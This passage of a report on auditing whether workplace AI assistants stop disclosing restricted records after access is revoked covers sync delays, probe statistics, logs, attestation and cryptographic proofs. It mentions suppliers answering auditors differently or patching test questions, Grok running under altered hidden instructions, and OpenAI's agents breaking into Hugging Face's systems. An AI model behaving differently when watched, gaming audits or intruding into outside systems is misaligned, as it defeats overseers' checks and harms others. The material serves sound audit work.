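If the assistant leaks less in December than in November, the cause may be a change in the model, the policy, the index or the way the tester scores answers. The questions may also have become a weaker test because the assistant or its supplier has encountered them before.

### Which policy applied at the time

Suppose human resources closes Dana's file to her team on 2 November. Two weeks later, Dana tells her colleagues about her heart condition and agrees that the assistant may mention it. An answer that names the condition is a leak on 10 November but correct on 17 November, when a refusal would be a mistake. So the tester has to store each result with the version of the policy that applied when the assistant answered.

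| Policy version | In force from | May the team learn of the condition? | Assistant must comply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 October, 09:00 | Yes | – |
| 2 | 2 November, 09:00 | No | 3 November, 09:00 |
| 3 | 16 November, 12:00 | Yes | 17 November, 12:00 |

The last column is there because no system applies a change instantly. If the assistant names the condition at 11:00 on 2 November, it hasn't missed the company's deadline, but the teammate has still learned about Dana's health. The tester should count such answers separately from clean answers and from leaks after the deadline.

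A supplier can also change what a setting does while the customer's records stay the same. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that SharePoint's control for limiting a site to certain groups would start applying to search results across Microsoft 365, including for sites that already used the control. At about the same time, Microsoft was removing the entry points to Copilot from sites that administrators had hidden from Copilot's searches, according to Collab365's *Microsoft tightens SharePoint restricted content discovery for Copilot*. An automated test that opened Copilot from such a site would stop working, and the missing result would not show that Copilot respected the site's permissions.

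The name of a setting can also mislead testers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe a switch that turns off file sharing in ChatGPT's Library. It prevents new shares, but members can still open files colleagues have already shared with them. A tester who recorded "sharing off" as a revocation would mistake this documented behaviour for a leak.

### How long a permission change takes to spread

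Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says an edit to an access policy on its platform typically takes effect in two minutes but can take seven or more. A change to a group's membership typically takes several minutes and can take hours. Removing someone from a group is generally slower than adding someone, so a tester who measured how soon a new member gains access would underestimate how long a former member keeps it.

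An assistant with its own index adds another delay, which depends mostly on how often the index copies permissions from the source. Google Cloud lets customers choose the interval for Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant. Amazon Q Business picks up permission changes each time it crawls the source, according to AWS's *Data source connector concepts*. (Amazon closed that product to new customers on 31 July 2026, according to AWS's *How Amazon Q Business connector crawls MySQL ACLs*.) Glean's *Connector refresh rates* gives default intervals for the company's workplace search product but says they are not guaranteed. Atlassian's *How Teamwork Graph connector permissions are kept in sync* lists what should happen in its assistant, Rovo, after each kind of change, but gives no times.

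| System and change | Published timing |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud, access policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer |
| Google Cloud, group membership | Typically several minutes, possibly hours or longer |
| Gemini Enterprise, users and groups | At the next sync, every 30 minutes to 7 days |
| Amazon Q Business, document permissions | At the next sync, hourly to monthly, or only on demand |
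| Glean, groups in Google Drive | Refresh every hour by default |
| Glean, Microsoft 365 groups for OneDrive | Refresh every 3 hours by default |
| Atlassian Rovo | No figure |

How long a permission change takes to reach the index depends on when it is made relative to the sync schedule. A change made just before a sync may take effect within minutes, while one made just after a sync waits for almost the whole interval and then for the next sync to finish. The change also has to reach the source's own servers before the index can copy it, which can add to the delay.

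Some syncs skip permissions entirely. According to Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), the connectors that bring outside data into Copilot used to update permissions only during a full crawl, which ran once a day for most of them. More frequent permission updates became generally available in July 2026. However, Microsoft's page about the connector for Dynamics 365, its business software, describes the older behaviour, in which the quicker, incremental crawls process neither deletions nor permission changes. A customer who needs to know which behaviour applies has to measure it.

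Hiding a very large SharePoint site from Copilot can take over a week, because a background process has to find and reindex every file on the site (Office 365 for IT Pros, *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works*, 2025). The files probably don't all change over at the same moment, so testing a single planted memo is a poor way to tell whether the rest are hidden.

AWS also offers a safeguard against accidental deletion that limits the share of documents one sync can remove from the index. A sync that would exceed the limit removes no documents. Suppose a company sets the limit at 15% and deletes 2,000 of its 10,000 files when it closes a department. That is 20%, so all 2,000 stay in the index, and by the same calculation they will stay after the next sync too, unless someone raises the limit. A tester who deleted one planted memo in an ordinary week would have seen it disappear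 on time.

### New information under an old permission

A delay in applying a permission change does more harm if someone adds information before the change takes effect. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) call this the "new enemy" problem and give two examples in *Zanzibar*, their paper on the system that checks permissions for Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube.

In the first example, Alice removes Bob from a folder, then asks Charlie to move new documents into it, where they inherit the folder's permissions. If the system ignores the order of these two changes, it may apply the old access list to the new documents and let Bob read them. In the second example, Alice removes Bob from a document and Charlie then adds text to it. If the system checks Bob's request against an outdated access list, he sees the new text.

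Bob could already have read the old text, but he was never entitled to the new text. Zanzibar protects the new text with a token. When Charlie saves his edit, Zanzibar checks his permission against the latest data and returns a token that contains the time of that check. The service stores the token with the new version of the document. Whenever anyone later asks to open that version, the service sends the token back, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as the token:

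time of removal < time in token ≤ time of permissions used

Every check on the new version therefore takes Bob's removal into account. Zanzibar doesn't need to fetch the latest permissions for each check, which would often mean contacting a distant data centre. According to Pang and colleagues, it can usually answer from a nearby copy if the token is more than ten seconds old. Bob may still see the old version for a short time after his removal, but he won't see Charlie's addition.

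An assistant's index can recreate the problem and make it last for hours. By default, Gemini Enterprise copies new and changed documents every three hours in an incremental sync, but Google Cloud says this sync doesn't include users and groups. Suppose the teammate leaves a project group at 09:00 and a colleague adds a note about Dana to the group's files at 10:00. If the incremental sync runs at noon and the next sync of users and groups runs at midnight, the index will hold both the new note and a membership list that still includes the teammate for 12 hours. Another permission check when the teammate asks a question might still block access to the note.

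A tester can check whether the assistant applies old permissions to new content by removing an account's access to a planted memo, then adding a new code to the memo and asking for the code from that account. The account was never allowed to see the code, so if the code appears, the assistant has used an old permission. An account that still has access has to ask for the code too, to show that the index includes it.

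### Estimating when disclosure stops

To measure the delay, the tester revokes access to a planted memo and asks about it after 1, 4, 12, 24 and 48 hours. If the code appears at 4 hours but not at 12, disclosure stopped somewhere in between. Statisticians call such a measurement interval-censored. In a hypothetical test with 20 memos, the results might look like this:

| Disclosure stopped | Memos | Total so far |
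|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 3 | 3 (15%) |
| Between 1 and 4 hours | 5 | 8 (40%) |
| Between 4 and 12 hours | 7 | 15 (75%) |
| Between 12 and 24 hours | 4 | 19 (95%) |
| Between 24 and 48 hours | 1 | 20 (100%) |

The median delay is between 4 and 12 hours, and the data can't narrow it further. If the tester checks different memos at different times, the intervals overlap, and the tester needs a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times.

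All 20 memos were safe after 48 hours, but by the same formula as for clean probes, up to 14% of revocations could still take longer. To say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of its revocations take effect within 48 hours, a company needs 59 tests without a failure.

The measured delay also depends on when the tester revokes access. If the index crawls the source daily at 10:00 and the tester always revokes access at 09:00, the measured delay will be about an hour, but an employee whose access is revoked at 11:00 might keep it through the assistant until the next morning. Revoking at random times over several weeks avoids this bias and keeps one slow crawl from affecting all the memos.

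Google Cloud warns that a recent change may not have taken effect everywhere yet, so the assistant can leak again after a clean answer. The tester should ask several varied questions each time and date the end of disclosure from the last leak, not from the first clean answer. Each memo also needs a different code for each of the five tests, so the assistant can't repeat an earlier answer from the chat history.

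### Separating the revocation from a more reticent model

Suppose human resources revokes an account's access to a set of facts, and in the same month the supplier installs a model that declines more questions of every kind. The tester asks about the revoked facts and about similar facts the account is still allowed to see.

| Facts | Stated before | Stated after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
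| Still permitted | 62% | 40% | 22 points |
| Difference | | | 33 points |

The revocation can't explain the fall in the permitted facts, so the new model is the likely cause. If the model had the same effect on the revoked facts, it would have lowered their rate from 60% to 38% without any revocation. The revocation then accounts for the rest of the fall, from 38% to 5%:

(60 − 5) − (62 − 40) = 33 points

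This is a difference of differences. With 200 independent questions in each of the four cells, its 95% range is about 21 to 45 points.

The calculation assumes that, permissions aside, the new model is equally likely to withhold either set of facts. If the revoked facts are medical and the permitted ones concern project deadlines, the new model may withhold health information more often than the old one did, and the tester would wrongly attribute that change to the revocation. A better comparison would use health facts about an invented employee whose file the account is still allowed to read.

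The 33 points are an estimate of what the revocation achieved, but compliance depends on the 5% of questions that still produce a leak. In 200 questions, that is ten leaks, each of which violates a policy that forbids any disclosure. An assistant that refused everything would disclose no restricted fact but would score −2 points on the same measure, because disclosure would fall by 60 points for revoked facts and 62 for permitted ones.

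The remaining 5% leak rate also makes the protection look stronger than it is. Without the protection, the new model would have revealed a revoked fact in response to only about 38% of the questions, so the protection failed on roughly 5 in 38 of them, or 13%. If the supplier later installs a model that reveals revoked facts as often as the first one did, the leak rate could rise to about 8% with no change in the protection.

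### When the scorer changes

Tavakoli and Sanderson keep the scoring model and its threshold fixed before and after a revocation so that the measurement doesn't drift. Keeping them fixed is harder over a year of audits, because the supplier of a judge model may retire it or change it without notice.

Suppose the true leak rate stays at 2%. The old judge catches 80% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of clean answers, so the measured rate is 2.6%. The new judge catches 95% of leaks but wrongly flags 3% of clean answers, so the measured rate nearly doubles to 4.8% although the assistant hasn't changed.

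A tester who has saved the full answers can correct for a change of judge. The old and new judges score the same few hundred old answers, and people label a sample of them, including those on which the judges disagree. The labels give the error rates for the correction formula. The tester can then rescore the whole series with the new judge, so that every month is measured the same way. Using an open model as the judge and running it on the tester's own computer avoids most of the problem, since nobody else can replace the model.

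### How probes wear out

A question used in a January audit may no longer be a valid test in June. The assistant may have saved the January conversation and answer from that memory instead of the index. A cache may return January's answer, which could hide a new leak or continue an old one after the repair. If the supplier trains on conversations, a later model may have been trained on both the question and the expected refusal.

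A probe can also become less informative once the supplier knows about it. Suppose the tester reports that "Why is Dana away?" makes the assistant reveal Dana's heart condition, and the supplier adds a rule that blocks this question. The assistant will then pass that probe, but a request to draft a get-well card may still reveal the condition. A supplier could also recognise the tester's account or questions and answer differently. Chauvin and colleagues raise this possibility for queries that monitor a model's API, though they note that inconsistencies elsewhere could expose the deception.

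A fixed set of questions makes it easy to compare months. If the same 300 questions produce 12 leaks in January and 3 in June, the drop can't be due to easier questions, though the questions may have become less effective at finding leaks through reuse. Fresh questions avoid this problem, but June's might be harder than January's. Tavakoli and Sanderson use identical wording before and after a revocation, which makes sense for a single comparison. They also recommend releasing the questions so that others can check the result. For a recurring audit, it seems better to release them only after retiring them.

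A tester can get most of the benefit of both by writing a large pool of questions before the first audit and drawing from it at random. All the months then come from the same pool and are equally difficult on average, even though the wording differs. One possible scheme for a year looks like this:

1. Write 3,000 questions, covering all the important subjects, folders and styles, and keep them secret.
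2. Draw 60 at random as anchors, and ask them every month.
3. Each month, draw another 240, ask them once and retire them. Twelve months use 2,880.
4. Ask both sets from a permitted account as well, to check that they still draw out the facts.

Because the anchors are a random sample from the pool, they should leak about as often as the fresh questions. If the two rates diverge over several months, the anchors have probably become outdated, or the supplier has patched them. One month is rarely enough to tell. If none of the 60 anchors leaks but 6 of the 240 fresh questions do, the difference could easily be chance, since six leaks spread at random over all 300 questions would all fall on fresh ones about a quarter of the time.

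Each repeat of the audit needs new planted facts as well as new questions. Once the assistant has given a code to the permitted account, that code appears in a conversation, so next month's test should use a new memo with a new code.

### False alarms in a long series

Some monthly tests look for a difference, for instance whether a judge flags more answers from the revoked account than from an account that never had access. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

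1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each monthly test then uses a threshold of about 0.4%, which keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%. The stricter threshold also makes real problems harder to detect. A test that would detect a given difference 80% of the time at the 5% level would detect it less than half the time at 0.4%.

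Repeating the test with fresh questions after each alarm is often better. The chance of two independent false alarms in a row is 0.25% a month, or about 3% over the year, and both tests would still detect that same difference 64% of the time. The company also pays for the second test only in months with an alarm. A company that tests hundreds of records every month can instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

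None of this applies to a leak that the tester has confirmed directly. If an answer contains a random code from a revoked memo, having run many earlier audits doesn't make chance a plausible explanation.

Continuous checking causes a related problem. An ordinary 95% range is valid for one look at the data, after a number of probes fixed in advance. If the tester looks after every batch and stops as soon as the result seems good, the chance of a wrong conclusion rises above 5%. A confidence sequence avoids this. It gives a new range after each batch, with at least a 95% chance that *all* the ranges contain the true rate.

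One way to build it resembles a bet. Suppose the tester wants to rule out a leak rate of 1% or more, and starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each clean answer multiplies the stake by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008. Each leak multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. (These factors compare a rate of 0.2% with one of 1%.) If the true rate is 1%, the average factor is

0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1

so the stake doesn't grow on average, and if the rate is higher, it shrinks. A stake like that has at most a one-in-20 chance of *ever* reaching 20, however often the tester looks. When it does reach 20, the tester can stop and rule out 1%.

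With no leaks this takes 373 probes, and each leak adds about 200. With exactly one leak it takes 574, whereas a fixed-length test that allowed for one leak would need about 473. The extra hundred or so probes are needed so that the test can be stopped at any time. Repeating the calculation for other leak rates and keeping those that the bet hasn't ruled out gives the confidence sequence.

### What a year of clean months can rule out

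Suppose an audit collects 300 clean answers every month. Each month's answers rule out a leak rate above about 1% for that month. Pooling the year's 3,600 clean answers lowers the ceiling to 0.083%, but this applies to any particular month only if the leak rate stayed constant. Otherwise it limits only the average over the tests. For example, a leak rate of zero for eleven months and 1% for one month averages 0.083%.

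A constant rate is a strong assumption for a live product. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected model changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a 42% chance of going a year without one, and that figure doesn't include changes to the index or the policy. After a known change, the tester should restart the count of clean answers from zero.

A fault can also begin and end between two tests. If a fault lasts 14 days and the tests are 30 days apart, the chance that a test falls within those 14 days is 14/30, or about 47%.

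| Length of fault | Weekly test | Monthly test | Quarterly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 days | 43% | 10% | 3% |
| 14 days | 100% | 47% | 16% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 33% |

These are the chances that a test runs while the fault is present. Finding the fault also depends on the questions asked. The Copilot email failure lasted about 30 days, so a monthly test would have run roughly once during that time, but only questions about the affected folders would have exposed the failure.

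For faults that affect every question, frequent small tests work better than rare large ones. A monthly test of sixteen questions has a 47% chance of falling within a 14-day fault. A weekly test of four questions uses about as many questions per month and would put eight of them within the fault. If each question has a 60% chance of eliciting the fault, those eight would find it more than 99.9% of the time. For a leak that affects one answer in a thousand, spreading the questions out makes little difference to the leak rates the tests can rule out, which depend mostly on the total number of questions.

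### When to test and what to keep

Some changes are announced, so an auditor can test again immediately. Between 29 September and 26 October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced three new models for parts of its enterprise product. It also retired the connectors that administrators had used to sync outside files, and directed customers to apps that read Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams in real time. A company that had measured the delay of the old connectors in September would have had to repeat the measurement with the new apps.

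Other changes come without warning. Chauvin and colleagues recount that on three occasions in 2025, X's assistant, Grok, answered users under altered hidden instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. No release note could have triggered a test in time, so an audit also needs to run on fixed dates. Scheduled tests have to be cheap enough to continue. The same researchers mention a project that tested five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

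| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Once a week, at a random hour | Four questions about a planted fact in each important folder, from a revoked and a permitted account |
| Once a month | The 300 questions from the pool, with matched questions about permitted facts |
| After revoking a sensitive record | Questions after 1, 4, 12, 24 and 48 hours, and again after the longest sync interval |
| After a new model, connector or control, or an alarm from a change detector | The weekly test at once, then the monthly one early |
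| After a change of policy | The questions whose correct answers have changed |
| After a change of judge | No new questions, but both judges score the saved answers |

Running the weekly test at a random hour keeps it from always falling just after a crawl. A company with few sensitive files could test less often, but the interval should be no longer than the briefest fault it wants to be sure of catching.

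To make the results comparable later, the tester should keep the following for every question:

- the time and time zone, the app, the account, and the groups the account belonged to
- the policy version, its deadline, and the list of records and alternative names it covered
- the exact wording, the date of its first use, and whether the conversation was new
- the whole answer, with its citations, any search results and the name of the model if the product shows them
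- the last known sync of the index and any recent alarm about the model
- the judge's version, instructions, threshold and verdict
- any error that prevented the question from running

Saving the whole answer matters more than saving the verdict, because the tester can score the answer again if the judge or the policy turns out to have been wrong. But the record also contains the restricted facts and the planted codes, so it has to stay outside every folder and mailbox that the assistant can search. Otherwise the assistant may find the codes in the record, and the next audit will report a leak that the previous audit caused.

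## What logs, code review and proofs add

After a year of audits, a tester may know how often an assistant leaks without knowing where the leaked facts come from. If the audits found no leaks, the tester may not know whether the access filter works or the questions missed its weak spot. The company that runs the assistant could often find out by reading its logs or code. Researchers disagree about how much an audit is worth without access to either.

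### Whether asking questions is enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only query a system can't examine it rigorously. The auditor can't try every possible question, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They also can't test one component alone, such as an output filter. A developer who knows the test can correct the answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box.

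An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which input changes push the model towards a bad answer, and can train the model a little further to see whether suppressed knowledge comes back. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the company's code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

A working auditor replied the next month in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). The post argues that an auditor should determine whether something is going wrong and leave finding out where to the people who fix it, because an auditor paid to do both would have a reason to find only fixable problems. It also denies that black-box auditors must guess at inputs, since its author uses all the historical data available on how a system treated real people. However, the audited company supplies that data, sometimes because a regulator insists. For an assistant, the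 data would be the log of employees' real questions and the answers they received, which an ordinary account doesn't provide.

Tavakoli and Sanderson claim less for their method, which they call a "first-line compliance audit". They accept that it reveals less about causes than inspecting the system's internals, which they suggest as a follow-up. The same audit works whether an operator deletes records, filters them or retrains the model, so an auditor can use it to compare very different products. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) similarly treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, because it works with any model and tests the behaviour people encounter.

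An experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) suggests that whether internal access helps an auditor depends on what the auditor is looking for. In one task, a developer sometimes replaced a small classifier's answer with its answer to a different input. The auditor's software did no better than guessing when it saw only the yes-or-no answers, however many questions it asked, but it improved once it could read the model's internal values. In another task, the software estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups. Internal access barely improved the estimate, but asking more questions did, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs.

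Goyal and colleagues also trained software to detect lies in language models' output, and giving it more access lowered its score on some kinds of lie. With full access, it scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Disclosure seems closer to the group comparison, since a leak by definition appears in the answer. Hidden use of a record is closer to the swapped answers, because the answer may show no sign of it. This analogy is only suggestive, because two of the three tasks used small classifiers.

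Some of Casper and colleagues' objections matter more than others for non-disclosure. The limit on what a finite number of queries can guarantee applies in full, as does the risk that a developer patches the test questions. A system may also treat a recognised auditor differently from an ordinary user. But access to the weights would add little in Dana's case, because the model never trained on her file. An auditor would learn much more from the index, the stored permissions and the filter. The weights matter far more if the model did train on the restricted material.

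### A defence with a missing step

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Mind the Hook*, give an example of what code can reveal. They built a small RAG system and tested it with five privacy defences. Three of these added random noise to the search scores. The code for each of these three also had a place for a second step to alter the finished answer, but nobody had written that step. In one of them, the answer passed through unchanged beside the comment "For now, return unmodified response (placeholder)".

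Li and colleagues wrote these versions themselves, so the finding doesn't show that any released product has the same gap. They measured each version from outside with a membership test and a program that counted the names and email addresses in answers.

| Version | Membership score on one collection (50 = guessing) | Names and addresses in answers |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5 | 3.93 per run |
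| First noise defence | 59.3 | 1.3% more |
| Second noise defence | 41.5 | 6.1% more |
| Third noise defence | 49.7 | 6.1% more |

A tester who ran only the membership test would have reported that the defences worked. A tester who ran both measurements would have seen that the answers still contained as much personal information as before, but not why. The noise might have been too weak or a setting wrong, but the code showed that the step didn't exist.

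Testing from outside could find this failure if the tester measured the actual answers. Reading the code showed why it happened and would have shortened the search.

The code also revealed a fault in the scoring. A different defence replaced real names with names from a fixed list, and the counting program ignored every name on that list. The count of leaked names fell to zero, but Li and colleagues don't accept this as evidence of protection. They ran a cleaner test with 150 planted email addresses. The attack recovered 53 of them without a defence and none with this one.

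These results all come from one small model and collections of 50 documents, mostly with a single run per setting. Code review shows what a program would do, but not which version a company is running. Reviewers also miss faults. Microsoft had all of Copilot's code and still released a fault that let it summarise labelled emails.

### What a log can settle

Suppose the company's assistant logs every search, recording who asked, when, which chunks went to the model, and which version of the permissions applied. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists similar fields and stresses that the system should write the entry when the event happens rather than reconstruct it later. *CATP* (2026) describes a system that does this for permission decisions. Its signed receipts copy the identifier of the policy used at that moment, so a later edit to the policy file can't change which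 policy the receipt records. The policy for Dana's file changed on 2 November and again on 16 November, and these entries would show which rule the system applied to each question.

If the assistant tells the teammate about the heart condition on Tuesday, the tester can check in the logs which chunks the search returned. If they include Dana's file, the likely cause is an outdated or mistaken permission. If they don't, the fact probably came from another document, a saved conversation or a summary.

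A log also covers real use. If employees asked 40,000 questions in a month, a complete log of the searches can show that none of them fetched Dana's file for anyone outside human resources. That conclusion doesn't depend on an elicitation rate, and a few hundred probes couldn't support a claim that broad. But the log doesn't rule out a leak from a copy, such as a briefing written from the file.

It is hard to show that a log is complete. Companies often protect logs with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it. If an independent party holds a copy of the latest code, it can detect later changes to the entries. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that the chain stays intact when the system never records an event. It cites an experiment in which researchers left out or fabricated 28 events. Checking the chained log kept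 by the agent's own software detected none of them, while checking a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

For an outsider, a log is therefore better evidence of a violation than of compliance. A genuine entry showing that the assistant fetched Dana's file for the teammate on Tuesday proves a violation if a full record of permissions shows that the teammate didn't have access then. The absence of such an entry proves very little unless the outsider trusts whoever kept the log.

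Entries can also go missing by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) notes that Open Policy Agent, a program that makes permission decisions for other software, holds its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest entries when space runs out. In *Separation of Duties*, a log silently lost 9.7% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.3% when eight did. If losses were random, the record of a single forbidden search would be lost almost a third of the time with eight processes writing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly states that completeness is not one of its goals.

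A tester can check whether a log is losing entries by accident by asking the assistant 50 questions at noted times and then looking for them in the log. If all 50 are there, random losses above about 6% are unlikely. This test wouldn't detect a company that leaves out only embarrassing entries. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) proposes giving users a receipt for each question. If a receipt has no matching entry, the log is incomplete. The method works only if enough users keep their receipts and hand them over.

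### Keeping restricted text away from the model

When the human resources officer asks for an announcement about Dana's absence, ordinary access control checks only the officer's permission. Dana's heart condition can therefore enter the model's context, and the team will then learn of it unless the model leaves it out of the announcement.

Microsoft researchers propose a stricter rule in Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues' *Position* (2025). The system should check the permissions of everyone involved before it gives the model any text:

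usable documents = documents the officer may read ∩ documents every recipient may read

If the officer can read 5,000 files and the team can read 1,200 of them, the assistant may use at most those 1,200 for the announcement, and Dana's file isn't among them. When the officer reviews drafts before sending them, the system may instead ask for explicit consent to use a restricted file.

With this rule, an auditor can use a good log to check the main question, whether a forbidden chunk ever entered the context. Otherwise someone has to find out whether the model can be made to reveal the diagnosis, which can take thousands of probes. The rule also makes the assistant less helpful, because hardly any internal document would qualify for use in an email to someone outside the company.

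Bhatt and colleagues apply the same rule to fine-tuning. A person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document it was trained on, so training on more documents leaves fewer permitted users. Their method finds sets of documents that share an access list, adds anyone else who can read all of them, and picks the combination with the most document-reader pairs. Microsoft has built a version of this into Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company data. The rule for retrieval remains a proposal in their paper.

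The paper leaves changes and errors in permissions, which are the hard part of revocation, for future work. If an employee loses access to one training document on Monday, the rule implies that the employee must also lose access to the model, or that the company must train a new one. If an old sharing link still opens Dana's file to everyone, the check will let the file through. The rule also doesn't protect a fact that appears in another document everyone may read.

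### Proving which program or search ran

Even if the logs are accurate and the code is clean, an outsider can't see which code the company's servers run. Hardware attestation is meant to let them check. The program runs in a protected part of a processor, which computes a fingerprint of the loaded code and signs it. The outsider compares this with the fingerprint of the code that reviewers have read.

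*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to show that an answer came from a system that ran a named, public safety check, while keeping the rest of the agent secret. The signed document includes a fingerprint of the answer, so the provider can't reuse the document for a different answer. A company could use the same idea to show that its system ran a permission filter.

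The delay is small. In *EnclaveX* (2026), which protects AI programs on both ordinary and graphics processors, a full attestation took about 1.2 seconds.

Attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is any good, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out. If Li and colleagues had attested their unfinished defences, the signatures would still have been valid. Someone also has to review the source code and show that it compiles to the attested fingerprint, which takes more expertise than most end users have, according to *They don't care about this* (2026). The outsider must also trust the processor's manufacturer.

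A zero-knowledge proof avoids that trust. It lets a provider prove that it performed a calculation correctly without showing the private data involved. Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, have built a working version for the kind of search that many RAG systems use. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one particular index. For each question it then proves that

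c = Commit(G) and R = Search(G, q)

where c is the published code, G the secret index, q the question and R the results. If the provider skips part of the search or swaps in another index, it can't produce a valid proof.

On a standard collection of one million items, a proof took 0.8 seconds to produce and 40 milliseconds to check. With 100 million items, producing a proof took 2.0 seconds. At that speed, a provider that receives 100,000 questions a day would need about 56 hours of computing a day to produce a proof for each one in turn. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement for a different type of index that needs less computing because the provider produces a proof only when someone challenges a result.

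Both systems leave out the step that matters most for revocation, which is checking that the index reflects current permissions. Suppose the company published a commitment on Sunday, when Dana's file was still open to the team. On Tuesday, the provider could search Sunday's index, return the file to the teammate and prove that it had searched correctly. Qiu and colleagues leave it to others to establish which version of the index is current, for instance through signed public notices. Avramov and colleagues don't prove that the index was properly built. Neither system checks the teammate's permissions or what the model wrote afterwards.

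*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) presents a proof of concept for showing that a request satisfied a policy without revealing private details about the requester. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) checks whether an answer follows from the retrieved documents. The check takes under a millisecond, and a proof adds about 11 milliseconds. This helps catch made-up answers but doesn't test permissions, so an answer that faithfully repeated Dana's diagnosis from her file would probably pass.

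### Why weights can't prove unlearning

If a company says that it has removed Dana's record from a trained model, an auditor can't confirm this from the weights alone. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) explain why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

Models usually learn in many small steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average:

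new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient

Different batches can have the same average gradient. In a model with one weight, for example, a batch that includes Dana's record might have gradients of 2 and 4, and a batch without it might have 1 and 5. Both average 3, so both lead to the same new weight. Real models have far more weights and the match is only approximate, but Thudi and colleagues found they could replace batches this way with very small errors.

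A company that trained on the record could therefore present a training history that omits it and ends at nearly the same weights. Proof of unlearning has to cover the process: which data went in, which program ran, and what the company did after the erasure request. Attested training could supply some of this evidence. The weights are still useful for finding failures, because a model that recites a unique planted fact has kept it.

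### Who can get this access

According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that deploys someone else's model typically holds the logs, the hidden instructions and the document store, while an outside regulator starts with only inputs and outputs. A customer of a fully hosted product may have less access than such a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside evaluators of the leading models often have only API access, granted at the developer's discretion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues for several kinds of auditor because employees and outside researchers see things that a developer's own testing misses.

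Even a serious incident doesn't guarantee outside investigators full access. Goyal and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

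Companies often cite trade secrets and privacy as reasons to refuse auditors access. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements, as inspectors do in nuclear plants, or send tests for the company to run on its own servers. The same approach would let an auditor search an assistant's logs without Dana's file leaving the company.

European law provides some access, mainly to regulators and business customers rather than independent testers. Under the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it follows the data protection principles, and authorities can demand information and inspect its systems. If a supplier processes personal data on a company's behalf, their contract must allow the company to audit the supplier. Dana can request her data and, where the law allows, have it erased, but she has no general right to read the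 code or the search logs.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic logging, as *Separation of Duties* notes. A workplace search assistant isn't high-risk just because it reads company files, though one that ranks staff for promotion could be. The EU has been revising when this requirement takes effect, so a company needs to check whether it already applies. The requirement doesn't entitle an outside tester to see the logs.

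The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. These audits cover the service's duties under the Act, so they wouldn't normally examine whether an employer's assistant respects a permission change on one personnel file.

A researcher risks losing even ordinary account access if the supplier's terms restrict benchmarking, as most of the terms that Abraham and Bucknall examined may do. Written permission is therefore worth seeking before a long audit begins.

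### The least access each claim needs

| Claim | Least access that can support it | What the auditor still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant disclosed this fact to someone without permission | That person's answer, the true fact and the intended policy | The answer is genuine |
| The leak rate on a defined set of questions is below a stated ceiling | An account without permission, plus a permitted one to show that the questions work | Future questions resemble the sample |
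| The restricted record influences answers | The ability to change the record and repeat the questions | Nothing else changed between the runs |
| The assistant fetched the record for this person | One genuine log entry and the permissions at that time | The entry identifies the right person |
| The assistant never fetched the record for this person | A complete log, kept where no search can bypass it | Whoever keeps the log is honest |
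| The defence acts on the answer | The source code and a planted-fact test | The company runs the same code |
| The company runs the code that reviewers read | Attestation and source that compiles to the same fingerprint | The hardware is sound |
| The results came from a particular index | A published commitment and a zero-knowledge proof | The index is current and its permissions are right |
| The company has deleted every stored copy | Inspection of the index, caches, memories, summaries and back-ups | Nobody kept a copy elsewhere |
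| The model has unlearned the record | Verified evidence of the training and removal process | The list of training data is complete |
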